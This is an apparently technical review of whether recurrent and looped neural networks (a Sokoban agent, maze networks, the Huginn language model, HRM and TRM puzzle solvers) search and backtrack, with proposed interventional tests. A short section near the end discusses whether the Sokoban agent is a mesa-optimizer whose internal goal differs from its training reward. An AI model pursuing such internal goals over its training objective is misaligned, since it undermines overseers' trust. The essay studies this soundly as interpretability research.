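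### Search that withdraws nothing

Breadth-first search never removes a label, yet textbooks call it search. A* also erased nothing on the five-by-five maze, even though it changed corridors. It followed the lower corridor for six steps and then turned to the top one, but the labels in the lower corridor stayed in place, and the next cell there stayed on the list in case the top corridor also got worse. A probe that only looked for labelled cells would have found the lower corridor there throughout. So a network that never erases a path may still be searching, in either sense of the word.

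A procedure can favour a branch without being able to withdraw it. Hill climbing favours a branch at every step and can't go back, which is why it got stuck in the same maze. The second premise describes what a procedure needs to recover from bad guesses, but some procedures guess badly and fail, and others always guess right. The course notes *7 Search* say that control without reconsideration is possible when the solver has a great deal of knowledge, "or an oracle". A maze network that always marks the cell next to the start, the shortcut suspected earlier, may be similar, because it makes no mistakes until the mazes change.

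Beam search avoids some bad guesses by keeping a fixed number of the most promising candidates at each depth and discarding the rest. With room for two candidates, it solves the five-by-five maze without backtracking, because it advances through both corridors together. But if the lower corridor split into two dead ends that both looked better than the top corridor, they would take both places, and the search would discard the only way out. Wilt explains in *Informed Backtracking Beam Search* that this discarding makes beam search incomplete, meaning it can miss a solution that exists. Complete versions go back to discarded candidates in the order they generated them, and Wilt objects that this often leaves the most promising ones until late. Backtracking has to be added to beam search, and a learned procedure could likewise favour some candidates without being able to return to the others.

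### Lowered estimates and withdrawn commitments

The third premise is close to true by definition. If a branch was withdrawn because it failed, something in the procedure must have detected the failure. But a procedure can evaluate a branch without committing to it, as a three-state example of value iteration shows.

An agent at a start cell can step to A or B, with a reward of −1 either way. Leaving the maze gives a reward of −6 from A and −2 from B. The best route goes through B, so the true values are −3 for the start, −6 for A and −2 for B. Suppose value iteration begins with guesses of −2 for the start, −1 for A and −2 for B, which are optimistic because none is below the true value.

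| Iteration | Start | A | B | Move that gives the start its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1 | −2 | none yet (a guess) |
| 1 | −2 | −6 | −2 | to A: −1 − 1 |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | −2 | to B: −1 − 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −6 | −2 | to B |

At the first iteration, the start's value still depends on the guess for A, so A is the best move. In the same iteration, A's value drops to −6. At the second iteration, going through A would give −7, so B becomes the best move, and nothing changes after that.

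In the earlier value iteration example, the values began at minus infinity and could only rise. Here they can only fall, although the update rule is the same. Each new value is a maximum over sums that contain the old values, so if no value rises in the first iteration, none can rise in later ones. Whether the values rise or fall depends on where they started, and is not evidence for or against search.

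In the table, the best move from the start was A until the computation took the high cost of A's exit into account, and then it was B. The earlier preference for A had no effect on anything else, although the change is easy to describe as trial and error. Value iteration updated A and B in the same iterations, and it would have computed the same numbers for both whichever one was the best move at the start.

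A* behaves differently with the same guesses because its preference determines which branch it expands. It scores A at 1 + 1 = 2 and B at 1 + 2 = 3, so it expands A first and finds an exit at a total cost of 7. It then returns to B, which still scores 3, and finds an exit there at a total cost of 3. If leaving from A had cost only 1, A* would have stopped with a total of 2 and never expanded B.

A drop in a branch's estimate withdraws a commitment only if the high estimate had made the procedure develop that branch instead of its rivals, and the drop lets a rival develop. Otherwise, the drop leaves the work on the other branches unchanged. Commitment is easiest to see in an agent that has to move while it is still computing. *On Backtracking in Real-time Heuristic Search* (Bulitko and Bulitko, 2009) studies algorithms for agents that must choose each move in constant time. In that field,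 backtracking means returning to a state the agent has already visited instead of moving greedily forward, and the agent has actually taken the steps it retraces.

Cui and Ye's criterion doesn't separate search from propagation. In the earlier maze with a penalised second exit, value iteration gave "down" as the best first move from the second iteration to the seventh, and "right" from the eighth until the end. By their definition this change is a backtracking event, even though value iteration extended every route at the same rate.

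When a neural network lowers an estimate or withdraws a commitment, activations fall in both cases, so a single measurement isn't enough to tell which happened. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the marks in their Sokoban agent's path channels resemble a Q function, which estimates how good each action is in each state. Targets produce positive marks, obstacles produce negative ones, and both kinds spread along a route. The researchers acknowledge that the resemblance is loose, because the marks don't reflect the penalty for each step. If their interpretation is roughly right, every route that the agent drops is also an estimate that fell. The route was still a commitment if its strong marks were holding rival routes back, and Taufeeque and colleagues do report connections through which the strongest direction on a square weakens the others.

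### A local rule that backtracks

A network made of local rules can search as well as propagate. Earle and colleagues showed this by writing a network's weights by hand so that it carries out depth-first search.

One channel of their network marks the cells that the search has visited. Another, the "pebble", marks only the newest one, which the network finds by subtracting the previous tick's marks from the current ones. Where several neighbours are free, the search moves to one of them in a fixed order (down, right, up, left) and puts the others on a stack, each with a number that records when it was added. When the pebble disappears from the maze, the search is stuck, so the network takes the most recently added cell off the stack and continues from there. All of this uses ordinary network operations: convolutions, simple nonlinear functions, connections that skip a stage, and pooling,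 which takes the largest or smallest value over the whole maze.

The network isn't strictly local, because its pooling checks every cell at once to find out whether the search is stuck. Depth-first search doesn't need this global check if each visited cell stores an arrow to the cell from which the search entered it. At each tick the search moves to an unvisited free neighbour of its current cell, if there is one. Otherwise it closes the current cell and follows the arrow back. Whether the search enters a cell next depends only on that cell's neighbours and their neighbours, which fit in a 5×5 patch that two ordinary convolutions cover. On the five-by-five maze, trying down before right, the search takes eight ticks to reach the end of the lower corridor, eight to come back and eight to reach the exit.

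Each cell in that maze changes only in response to nearby cells, so marks propagate. Together, the cells try a corridor, fail and take another, so the network also searches in the narrow sense. "Propagation" describes how one cell updates, and "search" describes what all the cells do over time. A processor running A* also consists of gates that respond only to their own inputs, so if local updates ruled out search, no machine could search.

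A process can't always be described as both search and propagation. Flood fill, for example, can't be described as trying one corridor before another. The local kernels found in the Sokoban agent don't show by themselves which process it uses, since such kernels could carry out either. A hand-written network also doesn't show that training would produce a similar one. The shortest-path network that Earle and colleagues trained activated every cell and then pruned.

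### What remains of the argument

Search in the broad sense doesn't require revision, because flood fill and breadth-first search explore a maze completely without it. Search in the narrow sense requires a preference for one branch that suppresses rival branches, and a way to lift that suppression. A change of state isn't sufficient for narrow search, because pruning, changes to the maze's walls and value iteration all produce one without committing to a branch. If a network withdraws its preference for a branch because that branch failed, this is strong evidence that it meets both requirements.

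A convolutional network can hold one route back even though it updates every square on every tick. One route may get longer at each tick while another stays two squares long because stronger marks suppress it. A network may work this way because it has a limited number of channels per square, and two routes for the same box compete for them where they cross. Researchers can measure how strong a commitment is by removing the favoured route and measuring how much a rival grows.

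### Four tests of backtracking

The tests below apply to problems where the network's likely first choice is wrong, because it doesn't need to backtrack when that choice is right.

The network must have favoured a branch that the input had not shown to be right. A weak probe on the picture of the board can't establish this, because the full picture always determines which branch is right. Researchers could instead compare pairs of boards that are identical except at the far end of one branch, which is open on one board and blocked on the other. If the network favours that branch equally strongly on both boards at an early tick, it formed the preference before taking the far end into account. Deleting the favoured branch from the hidden state at that tick would then test whether the rival branch grows faster than it otherwise would. Optimistic value iteration also shows an early preference,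 but deleting it wouldn't make the rival branch grow faster.

The revision counts as search only if the failure of that branch caused the network to withdraw it. Cui and Ye's definition requires only that one answer followed another, but an activation can also fall because it fades with distance, because a rival became stronger or because the input changed. To test the cause, researchers can keep the input fixed, find the signal that appears where the branch fails, and remove it. Taufeeque and colleagues did this when they forced the negative marks at a wall to be positive. If the failure was the cause, the branch should survive. Writing the same signal into a good branch should make the network drop it, while an edit of the same size on a square outside the branch should have little effect.

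For a revision to count as evidence of search, the network must take up a different branch after withdrawing the first. A route can disappear without a replacement, as it did in some of the levels without a player that Bush and colleagues tested. If the replacement was already complete before the withdrawal, the network may have developed both routes and removed one. Researchers therefore need to measure the length of each route at every tick and check that the replacement starts to grow, or grows faster, after the withdrawal. An edit that prevents the withdrawal should also keep the replacement short. If the agent follows the replacement in the unedited run, the change has reached its behaviour.

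The number of ticks must grow with the depth of the false branch. Testing this means repeating the earlier comparison of tick counts with a longer false branch and the same correct route. The false branch has to look good until its end, because otherwise A* would leave it early and its length would make no difference. The branch should also contain a fork. According to the teaching notes *Chronological Backtracking*, ordinary depth-first search changes its most recent decision first, so it tries the other arm of the inner fork before it returns to the outer one. If the inner fork comes after 5 steps and each arm is 10 steps long, a search that retraces its path takes 2 × (5 + 10 + 10) = 50 extra steps, while dead-end filling clears the whole branch in 15.

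A single pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers has no recurrent steps to count. Researchers can instead find the layer at which the correct branch becomes the leading candidate and check whether that layer comes later when the false branch is deeper.

The table applies the four tests to procedures discussed above, using a maze where the first choice is wrong but the branch it leads to looks good until it ends.

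| Procedure | Favours an unsettled branch and holds back rivals | Failure causes the withdrawal | Then develops another branch | Takes longer with a deeper false branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood fill when walls change | No | No: the input changed | No | No |
| Dead-end filling | No | Yes, but it never favoured the branch | No: keeps what remains | Yes |
| Optimistic value iteration | No: computes all branches alike | Yes, as a lowered estimate | No: the other branch was already under way | Yes |
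| Hill climbing | Yes | No: never withdraws | No | No: it gets stuck |
| Depth-first search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A* | Yes | Yes, if a worse score counts as failure | Yes | Yes |

Dead-end filling and optimistic value iteration do not commit to a branch, but both pass a test that blocks the failure signal and one that measures the time taken. A study that used only these two tests could therefore mistake either method for backtracking. It would also need to check whether the favoured branch had suppressed the alternatives.

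## Backtracking in the Sokoban agent

The Sokoban agent has connections that could remove a failed route and others that could suppress competing routes. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper on path channels, traces both effects to specific weights and tests each with an intervention.

### How a negative mark undoes a path

The extension kernels copy both positive and negative marks from neighbouring squares. A positive mark for "right" strengthens the mark on the next square, so the path grows, while a negative mark weakens it through the same weights. The negative marks come from the stopping signals at walls and other obstacles. When a path runs into a wall, the mark at its end turns negative, and over the following ticks the kernels carry the negative value back along the path, which erases the path. The researchers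 call this backtracking.

Backtracking works in both directions because the network has forward and backward kernels. The backward kernels carry a negative mark from the last push of a route towards the first, and the forward kernels carry one from the first push towards the last. The network can therefore prune routes that grew from a box as well as those that grew from a target.

The kernels can't tell a failed extension from the good path it grew out of, so something else has to stop the erasing. The small level used earlier to explain the kernels suggests what this could be. The box's route there ran right along the second row and then down to the target, and a backward kernel wrongly added a "down" mark at (1,5), just above the corner. Suppose a stopping signal turns this mark into −1, while every correct mark has strength 1. Under the idealized rule, with linear weight $a$ and turn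 weight $b$, the "down" mark at the corner (2,5) changes by

$$\underbrace{-a}_{\text{from }(1,5)} + \underbrace{a}_{\text{from }(3,5)} + \underbrace{b}_{\text{from }(2,4)} = b.$$

The first two terms cancel, so the corner keeps its mark only because the box's route arrives from the left. A path that connects a box to a target should therefore be harder to erase than one that stops at a wall, although the real weights are less regular than this rule.

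Depth-first search records which cells it has visited, so it doesn't enter a failed branch twice. Taufeeque and colleagues describe no such record in the network. It may not need one, because it receives the picture of the board at every tick. The wall therefore triggers the stopping signal each time, which should keep the branch from growing back.

### Choosing between directions on one square

At a fork, marks for two directions can be active on the same square. The short-term path channels inhibit one another there. Each direction strengthens its own mark and weakens the marks for other directions, an arrangement known as winner-takes-all. By the end of training, the average weight from a direction to itself was about 0.5, and the average weight to a different direction was about −0.2. If $u$ and $v$ are the strengths of two marks on a square, one pass through these weights alone gives

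$$u' = 0.5u - 0.2v, \qquad v' = 0.5v - 0.2u.$$

Each pass shrinks the sum of the two marks to 30%, but the difference between them only to 70%. Marks of 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.25 and 0.11 after one pass, and about 0.10 and 0.005 after two, so the weaker mark almost vanishes. In the real network, the encoder and the extension kernels keep adding to both marks, so the stronger one doesn't fade as it does here.

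The researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going right and then down, or down and then right. Both routes were visible during the first move, with similar marks. By the last tick of the second move, the network had settled on going down first, because its "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than its "right" channels do. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. So inhibition through these kernels removes one of the routes, at least on this level. Both routes were good, so this example shows the network choosing between plans, without having to recover from a failed one.

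The long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so the agent can store a push it will make much later without weakening the push it needs now.

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for the point in training at which the competition appeared. For copies of the network saved during its two billion training steps, they computed

$$\frac{w_{\text{self}} - w_{\text{cross}}}{|w_{\text{self}}| + |w_{\text{cross}}|},$$

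where $w_{\text{self}}$ is the average weight from a direction to itself and $w_{\text{cross}}$ the average weight between different directions. The value was about −1 for the first 10 million steps and reached +1 at about 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. However, this measure equals +1 whenever $w_{\text{self}}$ is positive and $w_{\text{cross}}$ negative, however small they are. It shows when the signs became right, and the weights kept growing for the rest of training.

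The researchers repeated the analysis on four agents trained from other random starting weights and found the same pattern. The paper's text reports it for most of the networks, but the figure caption reports it for all of them.

### A wrong turn on a 20×20 board

The clearest example of the network abandoning a route is in the 20×20 level with a misleading corridor, which the agent solves without any change to its weights. The researchers follow a path that grows backwards from the target and label three points along it D1, D2 and D3.

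1. The path reaches D1, where it could continue in two ways. It takes one of them.
2. It grows past D2 and runs into a wall at D3.
3. The mark at D3 turns negative, and the kernels carry the negative value back through D2 to D1.
4. The first branch loses its hold on D1, and the other branch takes over.

Because the path grew backwards, D3 comes before D1 in the agent's order of pushes. The forward kernels must therefore do most of the erasing here.

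The sequence resembles depth-first search, but the network updates the whole board at every tick, so it can extend routes for other boxes while it withdraws one branch.

To test this beyond a single level, the researchers collected transitions from 512 levels in which a negative mark lay next to a square on a planned path. They replaced the negative mark with a positive one of the same size, and counted a success if the mark on the neighbouring square no longer fell. The success rate was 85.1% for long-term channels (with a margin of 5.0 percentage points) and 48.9% for short-term channels (with a margin of 3.3 points).

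The researchers attribute the gap to negative marks having different uses in the two kinds of channel. In long-term channels, which hold plans for later, a negative mark usually means that the network is withdrawing a path. In short-term channels, it may also come from competition between directions or from heuristics that keep boxes from getting stuck. Changing the sign of a neighbouring mark wouldn't undo either of these. The researchers expect short-term channels to score higher with such cases excluded, but they don't report that score.

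The 85.1% score is good evidence that negative marks spread to neighbouring squares in many levels. It is weaker evidence that the network needs these marks to withdraw a path, because the edit also adds a positive push that the path never had. Setting the mark to zero would separate the effect of removing the negative mark from the effect of adding a positive one. Still, the edit failed in about half of the short-term cases, so a positive neighbour doesn't always preserve a path. The score covers only the next square, not the rest of the route or the agent's moves.

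### A longer route that wins

If the network withdraws routes that fail, it might also compare routes that succeed. In the earlier experiment with two half-built routes for one box, 13 and 7 squares long, the network finished both when each was two squares short of the target. The winner-takes-all connections then erased the shorter route, whose marks were weaker.

A method that added up move penalties, such as value iteration, would settle on the shorter route whichever one arrived first. At 0.1 points per move, the six extra pushes on the longer route lose 0.6 points, before counting any extra walking. This network instead suppresses the marks of a losing route, so a better route that arrives late may never replace a worse one.

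The network did choose the short route when that route had fewer squares left to grow. The researchers conclude that its choice depends more on how close a plan is to completion than on how short the plan is. In normal play, the shortest plan is usually also the closest to completion, because all routes start growing at the same time.

The experiment used a hidden state that the agent would rarely reach by itself, so it provides little evidence about how often the agent takes a detour. It does show that the competition between two routes depends on the strength of the marks where they meet and how early each route gets there. An obstacle can change both, because it sends negative marks along a route. The number of steps in a route affects the outcome only by changing how long the route takes to grow.

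### Abandoned routes in a second agent

Bush and colleagues had already used probes to read their own DRC agent's box plans at successive ticks, and had seen routes appear and vanish. They designed levels in which the obvious route fails. In one, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to the middle target. The box would block the corridor, so the player couldn't get to the left of it to push it right, or reach another box and target beyond. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced this one.

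In another level, the probe showed a short route after the first tick and a different one after the second. The short route required a push to the left that the player couldn't make. The picture of the board stays the same during all three ticks of a move, so a change in the input can't explain the revision.

The agent also revised plans that sent two boxes to the same target. In one level, the upper-left box could reach only the leftmost target, but for three ticks the plan sent the lower-left box there as well. Over the next two ticks, the agent rerouted the lower-left box to a different target. In another level, a box switched to a route that the network had begun to build from a second target before giving up the old plan. This could also happen if the network develops several routes in parallel and then removes some.

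The researchers also tested levels in which a wall vanishes and opens a better route. The agent formed new plans both in these levels and in those where a new wall blocks the obvious route. Replanning around a new wall fits the pruning mechanism, because the wall would send out negative marks. Replanning when a wall vanishes is harder to explain, because the old plan still works and nothing makes its marks negative. If this agent also suppresses alternative routes, the new route must somehow overcome suppression by the old one. A flood fill that can change its labels would switch to the shorter route.

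Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. They show five examples of each kind of revision, all on levels they designed to make the plans easy to see, and they don't report how often the agent recovers from a bad first plan. Their agent trained for 250 million steps on a symbolic version of the board, while Taufeeque and colleagues' agent trained for two billion steps on small images, so the two networks may withdraw plans differently. The idealized kernels also don't account for the blocked corridor, because they have no term for where the player can walk. Something in that network must pass this information to the box's route, and the probes don't show what it is.

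### A loop the network can't withdraw

The network can fail to withdraw a path when its kernels are too strong. In a 40×40 level, a kernel scaling factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop, and the network couldn't back out to explore other paths.

A closed loop is probably hard to break because it has no last square where a negative mark can enter. A path that stops at a wall has such a square, but in a loop each mark gets support from the marks before and after it. Once the kernels are strong enough to sustain this support, a stopping signal beside the loop may not break it.

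With the original weights, by contrast, the agent may be unable to withdraw a branch much longer than 10 to 15 squares, because the kernels that let positive marks fade after that distance also carry the negative marks.

### The four tests applied

The test for commitment is whether the network favours a branch before information from the board establishes that the branch is right, and whether this suppresses the alternatives. In the 20×20 level, the path had already passed D1 when it reached the wall at D3, which suggests an early preference. But information about the wall could have reached D1 earlier through channels that don't carry the path. Comparing two boards that differ only at D3 would show whether it had.

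The winner-takes-all ablation shows that one direction can suppress another, though only in a level where both routes were good. The suppression acts between marks on the same square, so beyond a fork, where the two routes run through different squares, both may keep growing, as the routes of 13 and 7 squares did until they reached the target. The network may therefore settle on a direction at the fork while still extending the other route further along. Deleting the favoured branch early would show how much that choice matters.

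The claim that failure causes a path to be withdrawn has the best support, because changing the sign of the negative mark usually saved the neighbouring square in long-term channels. However, long-term channels don't compete with one another, so the best evidence that a path holds back its rivals comes from different channels. Routes can also disappear for other reasons, as they did in some of the levels without a player.

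In the D1 example, the network takes up another branch after withdrawing the first. This order of events isn't enough to show that the withdrawal allowed the switch, because in an example from Bush and colleagues the replacement was already under way. To show it, researchers would have to keep the mark at D3 positive and see whether the other branch stays short. The experiment on 512 levels stopped at the neighbouring square, so it didn't test this.

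Nobody has tested whether the agent needs more ticks when the false branch is longer and the correct route stays the same length. The mechanism implies that it should, since marks have to travel to the end of the branch and negative marks have to travel back. At the maximum speed of three squares per tick, a false branch of 15 squares would take five ticks to explore and five to erase, or a little over three moves. If several false branches grow and shrink at the same time, adding more of them would take no extra ticks, unlike in depth-first search.

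The agent thus has the parts needed for search in the narrow sense, and they appear to work together in the D1 example. It isn't yet clear how often they do so in ordinary play, or whether the network usually favors one branch or extends several and prunes the weaker ones.

### Is the agent a learned optimizer?

FAR AI, the research group that analyzed the weights, had called its Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer before the group understood the mechanism. In 2024, *Pacing Outside the Box* introduced the network as the first clear-cut mesa-optimizer that researchers could study. It described mesa-optimizers as networks with internal goals that may differ from their training objectives. Hubinger and colleagues use a stricter definition that also requires an internal search. In another 2024 paper, FAR AI reported very little evidence that the network searches.

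Taufeeque and colleagues give more support for the claim in their later analysis. They write that their work answers the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist "in the affirmative", citing the planning process and a learned value function. They also find that the agent's goal differs from its training reward, because the marks ignore the penalty for each step, but they consider this difference benign.

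There is a reasonable case that the Sokoban agent searches. The network builds candidate routes, strengthens those that lead to targets, weakens those that hit obstacles, and acts on the ones that remain. It does this on boards it has never seen, and editing its plan changes its actions.

The objections concern what the network evaluates. It represents a route for each box separately, but a Sokoban solution depends on how the four routes fit together. A route can be perfect for one box and make it impossible to get another to a target. The agent clearly handles some of these conflicts, but Taufeeque and colleagues haven't traced a score for a complete plan covering all four boxes.

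The objective is also hard to locate. Hubinger and colleagues require a system to represent its objective explicitly, but this network's preference for short routes exists only in the speed at which its kernels extend paths. The network does produce an explicit estimate of its future reward, which the training algorithm uses. The researchers think it probably computes this estimate by counting active squares in the path channels. The estimate would then summarize a plan the network has already built, while the routes themselves compete through the strength of their marks.

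Finally, the explanation is incomplete in ways that matter for a claim about goals. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart, and the researchers don't know why. This bias would be a useful heuristic for search in the narrow sense, but it could also contain preferences that nobody has identified. Some of the unlabeled channels seem to matter mainly on harder levels, where the agent's choices would be the best evidence of what it is trying to do.

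*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about the work at FAR AI that led to the Sokoban project, calls a maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points. It adds that the network can pursue only a very limited range of goals, which makes it less useful for studying more capable optimizers. Dead-end filling never commits to a corridor, so on this reading a network can be a learned optimizer without backtracking. Evidence that the Sokoban agent withdraws routes then helps explain how it plans, but isn't needed to call it a learned optimizer.

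Taufeeque and colleagues became more careful about these terms when they revised their paper. The earlier version named a transition model and a value function in its title, and its abstract compared the network to bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at once until the two halves meet. The earlier version also described the strengths of the marks as analogous to a value function that decides when to backtrack and which branch survives. The revised version, published at ICLR 2026, has a title that names path channels and plan-extension kernels instead. It makes the comparison with a value function only in its discussion, with caveats, though it still uses the phrase "bidirectional search". Both versions include the experiments on negative marks and on competition between directions, so the change concerns how to describe the mechanism.

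## Changes of answer in looped transformers, puzzle solvers and chess networks

In the Sokoban agent, researchers could trace through particular weights how a wall made a route disappear. The evidence about looped language models, puzzle solvers and chess networks is usually less direct. Researchers read an answer from the network at successive stages and see it change. The network may have backtracked, or its estimate may have improved as more information arrived. Sometimes the change is an artefact of the readout, because the network never uses its state at that stage as an answer.

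### A language model that switches answers

Cui and Ye looked for backtracking in Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights. Its first two layers process the question, a block of four layers then runs repeatedly on the hidden state, and the last two layers turn the result into probabilities for the next word. Huginn's developers varied the number of loops at random during training, so the last layers learned to work after any number of loops. The answer researchers read after loop 7, for example, is therefore the one Huginn would give if it stopped there, and is less likely to be an artefact than an answer read with the logit lens.

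The researchers wrote 260 four-option questions. They ran every question for 30 loops, with the options in 25 orders, and averaged the results. One question states that starfish aren't fish and asks how to classify them. "Fish" led at first, and "echinoderm" later replaced it.

Cui and Ye count a change of answer as backtracking when one answer leads for at least three loops before another takes over. Huginn backtracked in 32% of cases by this definition. It dropped the wrong option closest in meaning to the question in 72% of these reversals, and the new answer was correct in 52% of them.

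Cui and Ye also report that cases with a reversal had 34% higher accuracy than the others, and they conclude that Huginn is more accurate because it revises. If they mean percentage points, Huginn got only 18% of the other cases right, which is worse than guessing. They more likely mean a relative difference, with 52% accuracy in cases with a reversal and about 39% in the others. Either way, they compare different questions, which may differ in difficulty. Comparing Huginn's answers before and after each reversal would be a better test of whether revising helps.

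The figures on abandoned answers have a similar problem. Huginn dropped the closest wrong option in 72% of reversals, the second closest in 22% and the third in 6%. These shares add up to 100%, so either Huginn never abandoned a correct answer or the count excludes such cases. A model that makes this many mistakes would probably abandon some correct answers, and those cases would show the harm revising can do. If the count covers only the three wrong options, chance would be 33%, not the 25% that Cui and Ye use for comparison.

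The pattern is consistent with an estimate that improves over time. Suppose one option gains 2 points in the first loop, because it resembles a word in the question, and none afterwards. Another gains half a point per loop as the network takes in the rest of the question. The first option leads for three loops, the two tie at the fourth, and the second leads from the fifth on. This switch meets Cui and Ye's definition of backtracking, although the first option never failed and never held the second back.

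None of the four tests of backtracking has a clear result for Huginn. The readout probabilities must add up to 1, so when one option's probability rises, the others fall even if nothing inside the network suppresses them. The tests for commitment and for failure require changing the hidden state, but Cui and Ye only read answers from it.

Cui and Ye did make the questions easier, by replacing the wrong options with unrelated ones. Huginn's probabilities took 54% more loops to settle with plausible wrong options than with unrelated ones. (The paper's abstract reports 54% shorter exploration on easy questions, but the reduction is only 35%, because the 54% is relative to the easy questions.) This resembles the test with a longer false branch, but plausible options also have similar scores, and any process that accumulates evidence takes longer to separate similar scores. When no option was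 correct, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 loops. Cui and Ye describe this as a search that ends only when it finds something, but if a network scored each option without searching, its probabilities would also stay spread out when none fit.

Even clear evidence of backtracking here would show Huginn revising its choice among given answers rather than a plan. All four options are in the input from the start, so Huginn never has to produce a candidate or extend one step by step. Cui and Ye studied a single model and write that nobody has tested whether larger looped models, or models that answer open-ended questions, behave the same way.

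### Two states that update each other

A recurrent network can also keep two hidden states and update them in turn. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built such a network (HRM) with 27 million weights and trained it on about 1,000 puzzles. If $\tilde{x}$ is the encoded puzzle, the two updates are

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\ z_H,\ \tilde{x}), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\ z_L),$$

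where $f_L$ and $f_H$ are small transformers. The low-level state $z_L$ updates several times while the high-level state $z_H$ stays fixed, and then $z_H$ updates once. In the usual setting the order is low, low, high, low, low, high. These six updates form a segment. The network reads its answer from $z_H$ at the end of a segment and runs up to 16 segments, and a learned rule can stop it earlier.

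A recurrent network often settles early, after which further updates change little. HRM's designers tried to prevent this by letting the low-level state settle and then changing the high-level state, so that the low-level state settles again at a new value. Training scores the answer after every segment and treats the state from the previous segment as a fixed input. Each segment therefore learns to improve whatever state it receives, and the answer after any segment is one the network was trained to produce.

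Wang and colleagues write that their puzzles demand "extensive search and backtracking". They describe the high-level state as directing the strategy and the low-level state as carrying out the search. But a puzzle's difficulty doesn't determine how a network solves it, because a stronger propagation rule can replace guesses. In their abstract, they claim nearly perfect results on complex Sudoku puzzles. Ren and Liu (2026) report in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM trained on 1,000 puzzles scores 55.0% on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles.

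*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses one two-layer network with 7 million weights for both updates. The network distinguishes the two updates by whether its input includes the puzzle, which is present when it updates $z_L$ but not when it updates $z_H$. TRM solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3%, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026).

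Several comparisons suggest that the gains come from repetition rather than from a division into planner and worker. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained a plain recurrent transformer with only one state, which solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM. An ordinary transformer that ran once got more than 30 of the 81 squares wrong. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared shared and separate networks with the same total number of weights. Sharing worked better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, but separate networks worked slightly better on Sudoku. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), adding states to TRM lowered its accuracy from 87.4% to 77.6%.

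### What the two states hold

In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) trained a network similar to TRM and decoded both of its states after every update. On Sudoku, the high-level state always gave a complete grid, even when the grid was wrong. The low-level state left some squares blank, and the blanks moved from one update to the next. This looks like a solver erasing a digit to try another.

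It may be an artefact, though. Training scored only answers read from the high-level state, so the output stage never learned to read the low-level one. A square may decode as blank only because its state doesn't resemble anything the output stage has learned to recognise. Shen and colleagues write that their labels describe how the decoded states look and don't establish what each state computes.

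When the network received the puzzle in both kinds of update, the blanks nearly vanished and the share of Sudoku puzzles it solved fell from about 59% to about 52%. Adding a token that identified the state being updated raised the share to 58.2%. The network therefore does better when it can tell its two states apart, but this doesn't show that it tries digits and erases them.

Rodrigues and Kang tested the states of the original HRM by changing them. The table's Sudoku figures are changes in the percentage of squares that HRM got right, and its maze figures are changes in the percentage of HRM's answers that were valid routes. Each step is one segment, numbered from 0 to 15.

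| Puzzle and change | High-level state | Low-level state |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku: set to zero at every step | −19.3 | Similar |
| Sudoku: stop updating from the start | −9.1 | Almost none |
| Maze: set to zero at every step | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Maze: insert the state from another maze | Little until the last step, then −26 | −43 to −56 from step 4 on |

On Sudoku, the high-level state seems to hold the developing solution. Setting it to zero at the first step lowered the score by 6.8 points, because later steps could rebuild it, but doing so at the last step lowered the score by 26.0. Inserting the high-level state from another puzzle shifted the answer towards that puzzle's and even changed some of the printed clues. In mazes, the low-level state holds most of the route, and the high-level state matters mainly for the final answer. Which state holds the solution therefore depends on the type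 of puzzle, which doesn't fit a fixed division between planning and detail.

Answers to mazes also changed little after the first segment, even though the mazes measured 30×30 cells. That segment contains six updates, enough for a transformer to join distant stretches of a route, so settling early is not evidence for or against search. Any trial and error would have to happen within that segment, which researchers have rarely examined.

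Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured how far single updates reach. They added noise to the hidden state at one cell and calculated how much of the resulting change stayed nearby. In a maze, "nearby" meant at most one step along the route. With $A[u,v]$ the size of the change at cell $u$ after noise at cell $v$, and $N(v)$ the cells near $v$, the measure is

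$$L(v) = \frac{\sum_{u \in N(v)} A[u,v]}{\sum_{u} A[u,v]}.$$

If changes spread evenly over the maze, $L$ would be about 0.026. In TRM it was 0.580 for the high-level update and 0.032 for the low-level one, so the high-level update made local changes and the low-level update affected almost the whole maze, the reverse of what their names suggest. Noise in the high-level state also had a spread-out effect on that state one cycle later, with $L$ at 0.039. Information can therefore cross the maze within one cycle, which rules out a flood fill that advances one cell per update.

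Shen and colleagues found the opposite, with low-level updates attending to nearer cells than high-level updates. However, they studied a different network and measured attention, which shows where a position reads from, not how far a disturbance eventually travels. Neither result is direct evidence for or against backtracking, because a short-range rule can carry out depth-first search and a long-range rule can carry out plain propagation.

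### False solutions in Sudoku

Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from segment to segment, as it would if the model refined its answers gradually. Ren and Liu plotted individual puzzles and found that the error dropped quickly at first, stayed level for many segments, and then either fell to zero almost at once or never reached zero. Averaging hides the sudden drops because they happen at different segments. If ten puzzles are solved suddenly, one at each of ten successive segments, the average error falls in a straight line. Rodrigues and Kang call the process iterative refinement, but they also averaged, so their results are compatible with sudden solutions.

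During the level stretch, the hidden state often stays close to a false solution, a wrong grid that another segment barely changes. Ren and Liu showed this by starting the network from many points around one false and one true solution. The network reached the true solution within one or two segments when it started nearby, but when it started near the false one, it stayed there for many segments or permanently.

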